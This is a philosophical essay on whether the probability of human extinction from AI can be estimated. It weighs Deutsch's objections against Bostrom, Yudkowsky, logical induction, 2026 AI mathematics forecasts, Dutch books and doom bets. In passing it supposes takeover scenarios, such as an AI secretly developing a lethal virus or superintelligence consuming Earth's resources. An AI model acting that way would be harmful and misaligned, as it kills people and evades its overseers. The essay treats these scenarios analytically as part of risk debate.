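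Deutsch objects partly to how people use the numbers. He says that someone who admits to one chance in a million has lost the argument, because the other side will multiply it by an infinite loss and demand any sacrifice. These calculations are usually less extreme. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That number is large but finite, so it can't justify every sacrifice. (Gowers also says that he doesn't really know how worried he ought to be.) Deutsch's complaint is a good reason to keep infinities out of the calculation, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can know the probability.

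### Wiles on the morning of his proof

People who defend Deutsch's view sometimes also cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem after mathematicians had tried for more than 350 years. Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he was close to giving up. He took a final look at his method, just to understand why it could not work, and suddenly saw how to complete the proof.

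Nobody was better placed than he was to judge how far away the solution was, yet he was near despair when he had almost reached it. The defenders conclude that nobody can tell how far away a discovery is until somebody has made it. If so, nobody can say how far we are from building a superintelligence or from learning to control one.

The story is striking but rather weak evidence. Wiles did not state a probability that morning, and he did take one more look. Even if he had said 5%, a single success would not have shown that he was wrong. Selection also weakens the evidence, since we hear about that morning because it ended in a proof, and hardly anyone records the mornings when a mathematician was right to lose hope. To find out whether such hunches are informative, someone would have to collect many of them, including those with unremarkable outcomes.

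The case is better evidence about how hard it is to predict timing. Someone working closely on a problem may have very little idea whether the answer will come today or in ten years, so we should be suspicious of confident dates for a breakthrough in AI safety. This uncertainty matters less over 75 years, just as someone in 1994 could have expected a proof by 2050 without seeing how to fix the gap.

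Deutsch also argues that a hard problem isn't necessarily unlikely to be solved, because difficulty attracts people. His example in *The Bright Side*, an excerpt from the same chapter, is President Kennedy's 1962 speech about going to the Moon. The project needed alloys that nobody had invented and would meet problems that nobody had thought of. Rational people still expected it could succeed, and Deutsch insists that their expectation "was not a judgment of probability".

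But Deutsch also says that Kennedy believed the project would succeed. Somebody who expects success surely thinks it more likely than failure, which means giving it a probability above one half. Deutsch can fairly deny only that anybody in 1962 had good grounds for saying 90% rather than 60%.

### The claimed bias towards pessimism

According to Deutsch, prophecy is unreliable and also "creates a bias towards pessimism". Forecasters have only today's knowledge, so they include dangers that people can already see but leave out remedies that nobody has thought of yet.

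Deutsch's best example is Malthus, who correctly predicted that the population would grow enormously but failed to foresee that food production would grow even faster. Deutsch argues that the population growth was no more probable than the growth in food production, but was more predictable because it depended less on new knowledge. Malthus compared the two as if they were equally predictable.

Another of his examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that the chance of new discoveries overturning the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". He too was judging future knowledge by what was known in his day. Relativity and quantum theory soon followed. Michelson had himself helped to measure the odd behaviour of light that became central to relativity, without realising what he had found.

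But ignorance hides dangers as well as remedies. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added a great deal. Better knowledge would have made their forecast more alarming. Similarly, a forecaster in 1900 who couldn't foresee nuclear power couldn't foresee nuclear war either. Even Deutsch's magically informed forecaster, who expects no global warming, is too optimistic.

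A participant in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* asked how anyone can know that forecasts of the future are biased if the future is unknowable. Another participant pointed out that it is inconsistent to expect the future to be better than one expects. Someone who knows that their estimates are too gloomy should raise them until they no longer know which way the estimates err. A forecaster who took Deutsch's advice seriously would therefore still assign extinction a probability, but would lower it to allow for unknown remedies.

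One could check for the bias by collecting many old forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and counting the errors in each direction. Deutsch doesn't offer such a count, and what he told Walker is mixed evidence. He said nineteenth-century writers were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it, and he blamed the later turn to pessimism on specific mistakes in universities and government bureaucracies. If he is right, the bias comes from the culture of a period and isn't built into prophecy. Walker's own collection of failed forecasts includes *The Population Bomb*, but also *The American Challenge*, which predicted that American growth would continue very aggressively.

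The claim can be defended if new knowledge usually removes more danger than it adds, because a forecast that leaves out new knowledge will then usually be too pessimistic. Deutsch believes that new knowledge does usually reduce danger overall, and he defended this view when Walker asked him about Nick Bostrom.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, a philosopher, compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. White balls are beneficial, and black ones destroy the civilisation that draws them. He infers that if people keep drawing, they will eventually draw a black one, unless they adopt extraordinary measures such as preventive policing or global government. He calls this the vulnerable world hypothesis.

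Deutsch thinks those measures are a recipe for totalitarianism and would also make destruction more likely by slowing the growth of knowledge. He objects to the metaphor itself too, arguing that drawing a white ball changes the contents of the urn. Each useful discovery, especially a fundamental one, can protect people from dangers they don't yet know about, so it reduces the number of black balls left.

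Deutsch is right that disaster isn't inevitable just because the drawing never stops, since each safe draw could lower the chance of a black ball. If that chance stays at 1%, the probability of surviving 100 draws is about 37%, and the probability of surviving 900 is about one in 8,500. But if it starts at 1% and every safe draw reduces it by a tenth, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the probability of never drawing a black ball is about 90%, however long people continue.

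But the probability of survival can fall towards zero even if each draw is safer than the last. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1/101 on the first draw, 1/102 on the second, 1/103 on the third, and so on. The probability of surviving n draws is then 100/(100 + n), which is 50% after 100 draws, 10% after 900, and approaches zero as the draws continue. The long-run chance of survival therefore depends on how fast the danger falls, and on Deutsch's own premises nobody can know that, because it depends on discoveries that people haven't made.

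Some discoveries may also add black balls. Carl Sagan argued against developing the technology to deflect asteroids, because somebody could use it to steer one towards the Earth. Deutsch thinks Sagan was mistaken and that we should develop it faster. He may well be right about asteroids, but his conclusion depends on weighing a new danger against a new protection, and the result could differ for other technologies.

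Deutsch does have historical evidence. He says our species is one of six or eight or more that could create explanations, and all the others are extinct. Nearly every past civilisation has fallen too. A little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved them, and none fell because it created too much scientific knowledge. So even someone who insists on judging future discoveries by past ones should want to make them faster.

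This is a fair point against anyone who treats ignorance as the safe option, but it is less convincing as a guide to superintelligence. No past civilisation had the means to kill everyone, so the historical record contains no comparable cases. The count also depends on whose knowledge we consider. Deutsch himself writes that fire and the sword destroyed many civilisations, and both are technologies that the victims' enemies knew how to use.

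### Expecting to survive

Deutsch accepts that if a high probability of doom is prophecy, so is confidence that things will be fine. He describes blind pessimism and blind optimism as very similar mistakes, since both involve claiming to know unknowable things about the growth of knowledge. He notes that Rees's fears depend on assuming spectacular progress in weapons and much less in defences.

Deutsch's own optimism is supposed to be different. It is the principle that "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge", which explains why people fail but doesn't promise that they will succeed. He told Sam Harris, in *Finding Our Way*, that nothing guarantees our species will survive, but that we know in principle how it can. A defender in the longer version of *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* also takes the principle to mean that people can live happily ever after if they learn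 how, not that they will. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still think that extinction is likely.

In conversation, Deutsch goes further than the principle allows by forecasting what people will discover and choose. He told Walker and Pinker that the fear of AI doom was a passing fashion and that fully general, human-like AI was probably a very long way off. He thought the most plausible way for such AI to lead to disaster was a revolt by systems that people had enslaved, and he guessed that people would not make that mistake.

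Deutsch could defend himself with a distinction he drew when Walker asked him about the passage in his book that discusses ending death from ageing within a few lifetimes. Deutsch said that if he had written that people *will* solve the problem within some number of years, that was prophecy and he was wrong to write it. He said "I expect this to happen" can be acceptable if it only reports a personal conjecture. The distinction is reasonable, but it also applies to Ord, who presented his one in ten for AI as a personal judgement. Ord's estimate differs from "I would guess that we will not make that mistake" only in including a number.

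### Remedies that come too late

According to Deutsch, whenever people try to improve things and fail, it is because "we did not know enough, in time". The words "in time" matter for extinction. He told Walker that we might be defenceless against an asteroid from an unexpected direction, because stopping it could require a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships that would take more than a year to build. The laws of physics permit such a fleet, but we couldn't build it in time if the asteroid were six months away.

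The worry about AI is that a system might improve itself too fast for anyone to respond. Pinker told Walker and Deutsch that this seemed remote, because even a very clever machine has to learn about the world by experiment, and experiments such as clinical trials take time. Deutsch agreed, and called runaway improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. To improve its hardware, a machine has to do science, and thinking fast won't speed up its experiments.

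This is the kind of argument Deutsch asks for, an explanation with consequences for the future. It counts against the most extreme scenarios, in which an AI becomes all-powerful overnight. But it doesn't show that people would have enough time to respond, because experiments would slow them down too. If an AI released an engineered virus that it had spent years developing in secret, the people looking for a vaccine would have to wait for trial results.

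Deutsch's general case for pursuing innovation also depends on people being able to try again. He writes that the harm an innovation does is always finite while the good can be unlimited, but he restricts this to innovations that do not destroy the growth of knowledge. An AI that killed everyone would end the human growth of knowledge and leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

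## Whether an outcome can be forecast without foreseeing the discoveries behind it

Deutsch argues that because nobody knows what people will discover, nobody knows how likely the outcome is. One reply is that people often know how a process will end without knowing the steps. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to foresee either man's moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both players, the one that looks best to him. He still expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief.

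His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident enough of reaching the airport to get into the car. That confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

Deutsch could accept both examples. We understand why the better player usually wins, so "Kasparov will win" follows from an explanation, which makes it what Deutsch calls a prediction rather than a prophecy. The disagreement is then about whether anyone understands superintelligence well enough to make a similar forecast.

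Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think human extinction from superintelligent AI can be forecast without foreseeing how it would happen. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They expect a superintelligence to consume the Earth for resources, whatever its goal and methods. This is like predicting that a chess player will lose to a much stronger opponent without knowing what the moves will be. They also say that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save her.

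### What the chess forecast depends on

Chess players use a long record of games to turn differences in skill into probabilities. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 2,850, roughly Kasparov's peak, should therefore average about 0.88 points a game against a grandmaster rated 2,500. Anyone can check the formula against past games, but there is no record of contests between people and superintelligences.

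Chess also has fixed rules that leave a great deal of room for skill. Noughts and crosses leaves so little that a careful ten-year-old can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. How much extra intelligence helps depends on the game, and people disagree about which game the real world resembles. Pinker and Deutsch said that even a very clever machine must wait for the results of its experiments, in effect arguing that intelligence alone can achieve less in the real world than Yudkowsky supposes.

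The biggest difference is in the goals. Kasparov wants to win, which means his opponent loses, but a superintelligence might want something compatible with human survival. If it wanted people to flourish, the reasoning in Yudkowsky's airport example would predict that they will. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further premise, that the goals a powerful AI is likely to end up with would lead it to take the resources people need to live. That may be true, but the chess example is no evidence for it. Its truth also depends on whether people learn to control an AI's goals before they build a superintelligence, which is the kind of future knowledge Popper and Deutsch had in mind. So the chess example refutes the general claim that nobody can forecast the result of unforeseen ideas, but it is little help in estimating the probability of extinction.

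### Putting a price on unproved theorems

The chess comparison is imperfect because someone who forecasts a game stands outside it, and Popper's proof was about predictors trying to foresee their own results. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a closer comparison. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about its own probabilities.

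Standard probability theory has trouble representing uncertainty about claims that reasoning alone could settle. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2", as every truth of arithmetic does, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly put the probability that it is a 7 at 10%.

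The algorithm works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day a slow theorem-prover publishes more results. The traders are computer programs that use these results and past prices to decide what to buy or sell. Suppose some other program has printed only even numbers so far. One trader might bet that its next output, which nobody has calculated yet, will also be even. If this trader keeps making money, the prices don't yet reflect the pattern.

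Each day the algorithm combines the strategies of many such traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. A strategy that has done well counts for more in the combination, so the prices come to reflect the pattern it exploits. In the long run, no trader that runs reasonably fast and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. As a result, the prices move towards the truth before the proofs arrive, or "outpace their underlying deductive process", as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues put it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

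The prices also become calibrated in the limit. For example, if no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. The algorithm comes to give its future prices more weight than its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

Popper's predictor can't know at noon what result it will reach at one o'clock, but it can assign reasonable probabilities to the possible results. A reasoner can therefore have coherent credences about the outcome of future reasoning, even its own.

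The prices need not be accurate by any particular date, however. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with "poor convergence bounds", and they call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. They also prove that replacing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect the guarantees. A market's prices could be nonsense for its first million days and still meet their definition, and fewer than 30,000 days remain before 2100.

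The market also needs feedback. Its prices for the digits of π improve because the theorem-prover keeps settling similar statements, so good traders get richer and bad ones lose money. Forecasts of human extinction get no such feedback, and reasoning alone can't settle the question because it concerns the physical world.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians do get feedback, and they got a lot of it in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, during a wave of results by AIs and by people using them. The previous record was four in a whole year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

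Suppose a forecaster had taken the record of four a year as the normal rate. The usual model for counting rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If the expected number in a period is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

At a rate of four events a year, the expected number in six months is λ = 2. The probabilities of 32 or more events add up to about 2 in 10²⁷.

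Four a year was already well above the historical rate. According to djbinder, fewer of the top 100 problems were resolved from 1992 to 2025 than in those six months, so the average over that earlier period was less than one a year. An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that half of the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia get resolved in about 100 years, though it warned that various biases probably distort the data. That half-life gives each problem about a 0.7% chance of being resolved per year, or about 0.7 resolutions a year for a list of 100. The two methods gave similar rates, and both described the past fairly well.

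The model was wrong to assume a constant rate and independent solutions. AI raised the rate, and a single system could solve many problems at once. A forecaster who had thought there was a 1% chance that AI would raise the expected number to 32 would have given the actual result, or a more extreme one, a probability of about one in 200. That is still low, but it is far higher than 2 in 10²⁷, and all of the increase comes from allowing for a change in how people make discoveries.

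### Whether anyone saw it coming

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Before 2026, only one had been solved. Forecasters had published dated probabilities that AI would solve another, so we can compare their forecasts with what happened.

The best-documented forecasts come from the expert panel that Tetlock and Karger (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). In August and September 2025, its organisers asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers of 277 experts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

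These forecasts are hard to grade because the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute accepted the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, Dan Mayland explains that he found this rule and put the 2027 probability at 2%. A proof from November 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so he will almost certainly get an excellent score for 2027. But that score will reflect his careful reading of the rules and will be very weak evidence of whether he foresaw the proof.

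Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the experts' median. A January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. This was quite close for a forecast of a discovery, although the Riemann proof came from a different company about four months after that period ended, and press reports had suggested that Hassabis meant another problem, on the equations of fluid flow.

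Forecasters on Metaculus did worse, though they faced a stricter question. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required an AI to work alone and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In about June 2026, when only 17 people had taken part, the median forecast was December 2035, and the probability of it happening before 2030 was 26.5%. In an earlier question, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, and the combined forecast in November 2025 was 38%.

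Being nearer to the event didn't help much. In August 2026, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that OpenAI had tried its new model on the Millennium problems without success, and guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that on 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had posed, or about 9%, even counting partial solutions. OpenAI's earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which would have implied about 1,800 results. A forecaster could have relied on either the commenter's guess or OpenAI's announced rate and been badly wrong.

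Predicting which problems AI would solve was no easier. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn AIs, alone or with human help, had solved ten of the 49 open problems in a collection called FrontierMath. The ten included one of the three problems whose solution the organisers thought would be a breakthrough, but only two of the 18 they ranked lower, as "solid". In late September, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that nobody in his field could predict where it would be in two years, "or even three months".

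The experts' reasons are more informative than their medians. According to LEAP, those who gave low probabilities often pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or thought that current AI could not make "deep conceptual breakthroughs". Those who gave high probabilities tended to cite AI's rapid progress on mathematical tests, the fact that proofs can be checked, and Hassabis's statement. People who followed the trend did better than those who followed the base rate, although no law guaranteed that the trend would continue. This counts somewhat against Masrani's objection that AI forecasts rest on trends. But it is only one case, and someone who extrapolates every steep trend will often be wrong.

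None of these forecasters knew how the proof would go, but they still gave sensible odds that there would be one. They were much worse at predicting when it would come. Mathematics should also be easier to forecast than extinction, because its problems have exact statements, computers can check the answers, and forecasters had already watched AI attempt thousands of similar problems.

### Whether AI creates knowledge

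The events of 2026 also raise a difficulty for Deutsch's argument about the creation of new knowledge, which he developed with human creativity in mind. If AI now creates knowledge too, nobody can foresee its discoveries either.

Deutsch has doubted that language models think in the relevant sense. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, rather than mechanically translating "prompts into output". He says science begins when somebody sees a problem, guesses at an explanation and then criticises it. But he agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a future model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it.

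In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946, which was how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Deutsch commented "Amazing" when Gowers announced the result. Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk, complained in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* that this did not answer the question he had put to Deutsch, whether the proof was new knowledge. Shapira had earlier debated Brett Hall, who took the view that AI creates no new knowledge.

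A more moderate view is that AI recombines what people already know. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published in August on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divided the AI results so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The answer to Erdős's question, for instance, used ideas from algebraic number theory. An expert in that field could probably have found it, but had no particular reason to look. The essay counted this as a form of creativity, but noted that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. It predicted that AI would probably overcome this limit "sooner rather than later".

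The October results weakened part of this account. Only 21% of them were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. It is harder to say whether the rest merely recombined known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He had used the trick in a paper with a colleague, so the AI had not invented it, but he called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports a stronger case of originality. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, said that the AI's proof of it introduced a completely new construction.

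Deutsch could reply that OpenAI's staff chose the 4,000 problems, so the models still hadn't chosen what to work on. That does distinguish them from Wiles, who had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since childhood. But many doctoral students get their problem from a supervisor and still get credit for creating the proof. Choosing a problem may therefore be unnecessary for making a discovery, even if it is essential to being a person, as Deutsch thinks.

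Who is right may not matter to the risk of extinction. If AI designed a lethal virus by recombining known techniques, people would be in as much danger as if it had first developed a new theory of viruses. Hall's view would not make AI easier to forecast either. Deutsch's argument rules out forecasts where new knowledge will make a difference. If models create no new knowledge, his argument does not imply that their results are unpredictable, yet mathematicians still failed to predict them.

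Popper's proof already applied to AI, and Deutsch's argument applies in full too if AI creates knowledge. An AI might discover a reliable way to control other AIs, or a weapon nobody can defend against, and we can't know in advance which will come first. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that everyone will die, because their forecast assumes that neither people nor AIs will find a solution in time. It counts equally against anyone who is confident that people will keep up. Aaronson writes of what mathematicians could do "if and when" they understood the ideas in all 372 papers, so discoveries in mathematics have already arrived faster than people can absorb them.

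## Whether ignorance can be expressed as a number, a range or neither

The forecasters who gave odds on the Millennium problems had a long record of mathematical results to go on, but nobody has a similar record for superintelligence. Someone with so little evidence might still state a single credence for extinction from AI, such as 10%, or give a range, such as 1% to 50%, or refuse to use numbers at all. All three positions have serious defenders, who disagree partly about what a probability is for.

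### Prices that guarantee a loss

The standard argument for single credences is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the early twentieth century. Suppose for now that somebody could collect on a ticket that pays $1 if AI causes extinction before 2100. If Anna's credence in extinction is 20%, she should think 20 cents a fair price at which to buy or sell the ticket. Suppose she also thinks 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if AI does not cause extinction. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one will pay, so Anna gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whatever happens. If her two prices had added up to less than $1, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her, and she would have lost the difference.

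Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that a bookmaker can construct one against anyone whose prices break the rules of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: with some limits on the bets allowed, nobody can do this to a person whose prices obey the rules.

Anna can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and she could even profit from her mistake if someone let her sell both tickets at her own prices. Ramsey and de Finetti cared about the loss because they thought it revealed an inconsistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but Anna values them at $1.10.

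The theorem puts very few limits on what she may believe. She would be consistent if she gave extinction a probability of 20% and no extinction 80%, or 1% and 99%, or 90% and 10%. The theorem also assumes that she would buy or sell each ticket at the same price. Suppose instead that she would pay at most 1 cent for the extinction ticket and sell it for no less than 50, and would pay at most 50 cents for the other ticket and sell it for no less than 99. Nobody could make a Dutch book against her at these prices either. So the argument is a good reason to make one's probabilities consistent, but it doesn't show that a person needs a single probability for each outcome.

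### Betting on the end of the world

Betting prices also can't measure how likely someone thinks extinction is. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay Anna or to spend her winnings, so the extinction ticket is worthless to her however likely she thinks extinction is. We would wrongly infer from her prices that her credence was zero.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after it happens, so in these bets the optimist pays first. Econlib (2012) compared this to writing an "uninsurance policy". The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan (2017) paid him $100 and will get back $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030.

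Either man's credence is hard to work out from these terms. Suppose Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation. A debt of $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, so he would break even if the chance of doom were 35%, leaving a 65% chance that he would have to repay the $200. If he could borrow only at 5.5%, the debt would grow to about $200, and he would break even with no chance of doom. Caplan saw the bet as mainly about whether interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't necessarily represent a strong view of his. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of survival.

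In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, in which he paid $250 in return for $500 by the same date. With less than four years to go, the break-even probability is about 46% if interest is again 2%. The bet shows only which side of 46% each person is on. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another such bet. Colbourn expected human-level AI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% once it existed. The other man put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, but he would presumably have taken the same bet even if he had thought the risk was a thousand times higher.

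Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. That may be fair to someone who puts the probability of doom at 90%, but someone who puts it at 20% still sees an 80% chance of having to repay the money.

### Alexander's defence of single numbers

Scott Alexander defends single numbers without relying on Dutch books. His 2024 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, gives five arguments and his own figure of 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100.

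His first argument for using numbers is that they are convenient. An expert may call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though she thinks the second is far less likely. Percentages let her express that difference. The word "unlikely" also covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of a Mars landing, but a space agency would plan differently for each.

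Alexander next argues that a probability need not show how much the person giving it knows. He imagines a fair coin, then a coin biased in an unknown direction. The third "coin" is some unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose outcomes he has divided into two groups and arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although we know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the third. Alexander sees no problem with this, because people who want to know how much evidence is behind a number can ask.

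Alexander's third argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using their numbers than random ones. If someone objects that the 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it in exactly the same way.

He also denies that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He thinks reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from AI is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that an expert has found some arguments convincing, and can go and read them.

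Alexander answers the objection that we know much less about AI than about rockets or presidents. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion. He says somebody with no knowledge at all should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd do so because they know quite a lot, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

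Podcast co-hosts Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg replied to all five arguments in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They think it "insane" to use 50% to mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea. In their view, it is Alexander's use of probability that cripples communication. They quote the forecaster Michael Story, who says that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's adviser, valued not only forecasts but also explanations of what was going on, which helped officials think about their options.

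Chugg and Masrani have a point that 50% can stand for two different beliefs about the coins. Suppose each of the first two coins lands heads ten times in a row. The fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next throw. For the coin of unknown bias, if every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the chance rises to 11/12, or about 92%, by Laplace's rule of succession (after s heads in n throws, the chance of another is (s + 1)/(n + 2)). Alexander is right that one can ask for more than the number, but published figures for extinction usually circulate without that extra information.

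The difference between "marginal" guarantees, which hold on average, and "conditional" guarantees, which hold for each type of case, weakens the argument from Samotsvety. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 events and 20 of them happen, her record looks perfect. But perhaps ten of the questions were about new technology and eight of those events happened, while only 12 of the other 90 did. Her success on average would then be no reason to trust her 20% for a new technology.

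### Why total ignorance does not mean 50%

Alexander's 50% for someone who knows nothing comes from the principle of indifference, under which a person gives equal probabilities to possibilities if she has no more reason to believe one than another. But the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If they are "everyone dies" and "people survive", the probability of extinction is a half. If she splits survival into "people survive and control AI" and "people survive under AI's control", the probability of extinction falls to a third, even though she has learned nothing new.

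In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes a book that somebody is about to take from a shelf. We know only that its cover is a single colour. The probability that the cover is red is 1/2 if we treat red and not red as equally likely, but 1/n if we treat n colours as equally likely, and n depends on whether we count turquoise as a separate colour.

Using 50% for every unfamiliar danger can lead to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone equally ignorant about AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war might give each a 50% chance of being the cause of human extinction this century. Her credences would add up to 150%. A bookmaker could sell her a 50-cent ticket on each danger that pays $1 if that danger is the cause. She would spend $1.50 and get back at most $1, since at most one ticket can pay.

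Greaves doesn't reject the principle altogether. It gives the right answer for a coin we know nothing about, and statisticians rely on something like it when they analyse medical trials. These cases are symmetrical. If we swap the labels "heads" and "tails", for example, our evidence stays the same. All three of Alexander's coins are symmetrical in this way, so he is right about them. Extinction and survival are not interchangeable, and Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires equal credences just because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

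The starting point can still affect the result, although Alexander might answer that it hardly matters because he moves away from 50% as soon as he considers what he knows. Suppose the rest of his evidence is four times as probable if people survive as it is if they die out. He then ends at 20% if he starts from a half, but at 11% if he starts from a third.

### Refusing to give a number

Chugg and Masrani defended the opposite position in a debate with Liron Shapira, who began by asking each of them for the probability of doom. Chugg said that any number he gave would be a gut hunch and would vary wildly from day to day. Masrani said that he had a principle against putting numbers on his beliefs, but that he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. Shapira then asked more broadly whether there was more than a one in a million chance that humanity would die out, or go back to living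 like cavemen, within a hundred years, and Masrani answered that numbers were meaningless.

Deutsch and Chugg make an exception for asteroids, because astronomers have counted them and can explain their movements. They object to comparing a figure like that with Ord's one in ten for AI as if the two were measurements of the same kind. Like Deutsch, Chugg thought numbers like Ord's added nothing. If one analyst put the risk of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 50, he said, they would start to argue about mobilisation, weapons and incentives.

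Early in the debate, Shapira also asked whether the next century seemed like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani called it solid but said, when asked, that he would not have said the same on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis. He was also happy to rate the strength of his beliefs on a five-point or ten-point scale, as people do in surveys, provided nobody called the rating a probability.

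This is a large concession, because "solid" is a forecast. If it would have been the wrong word in October 1962, then it depends on evidence, as a probability does. The remaining objection is mainly that a percentage makes a hunch look more precise than it is, and that people will then multiply it or compare it with better-supported figures.

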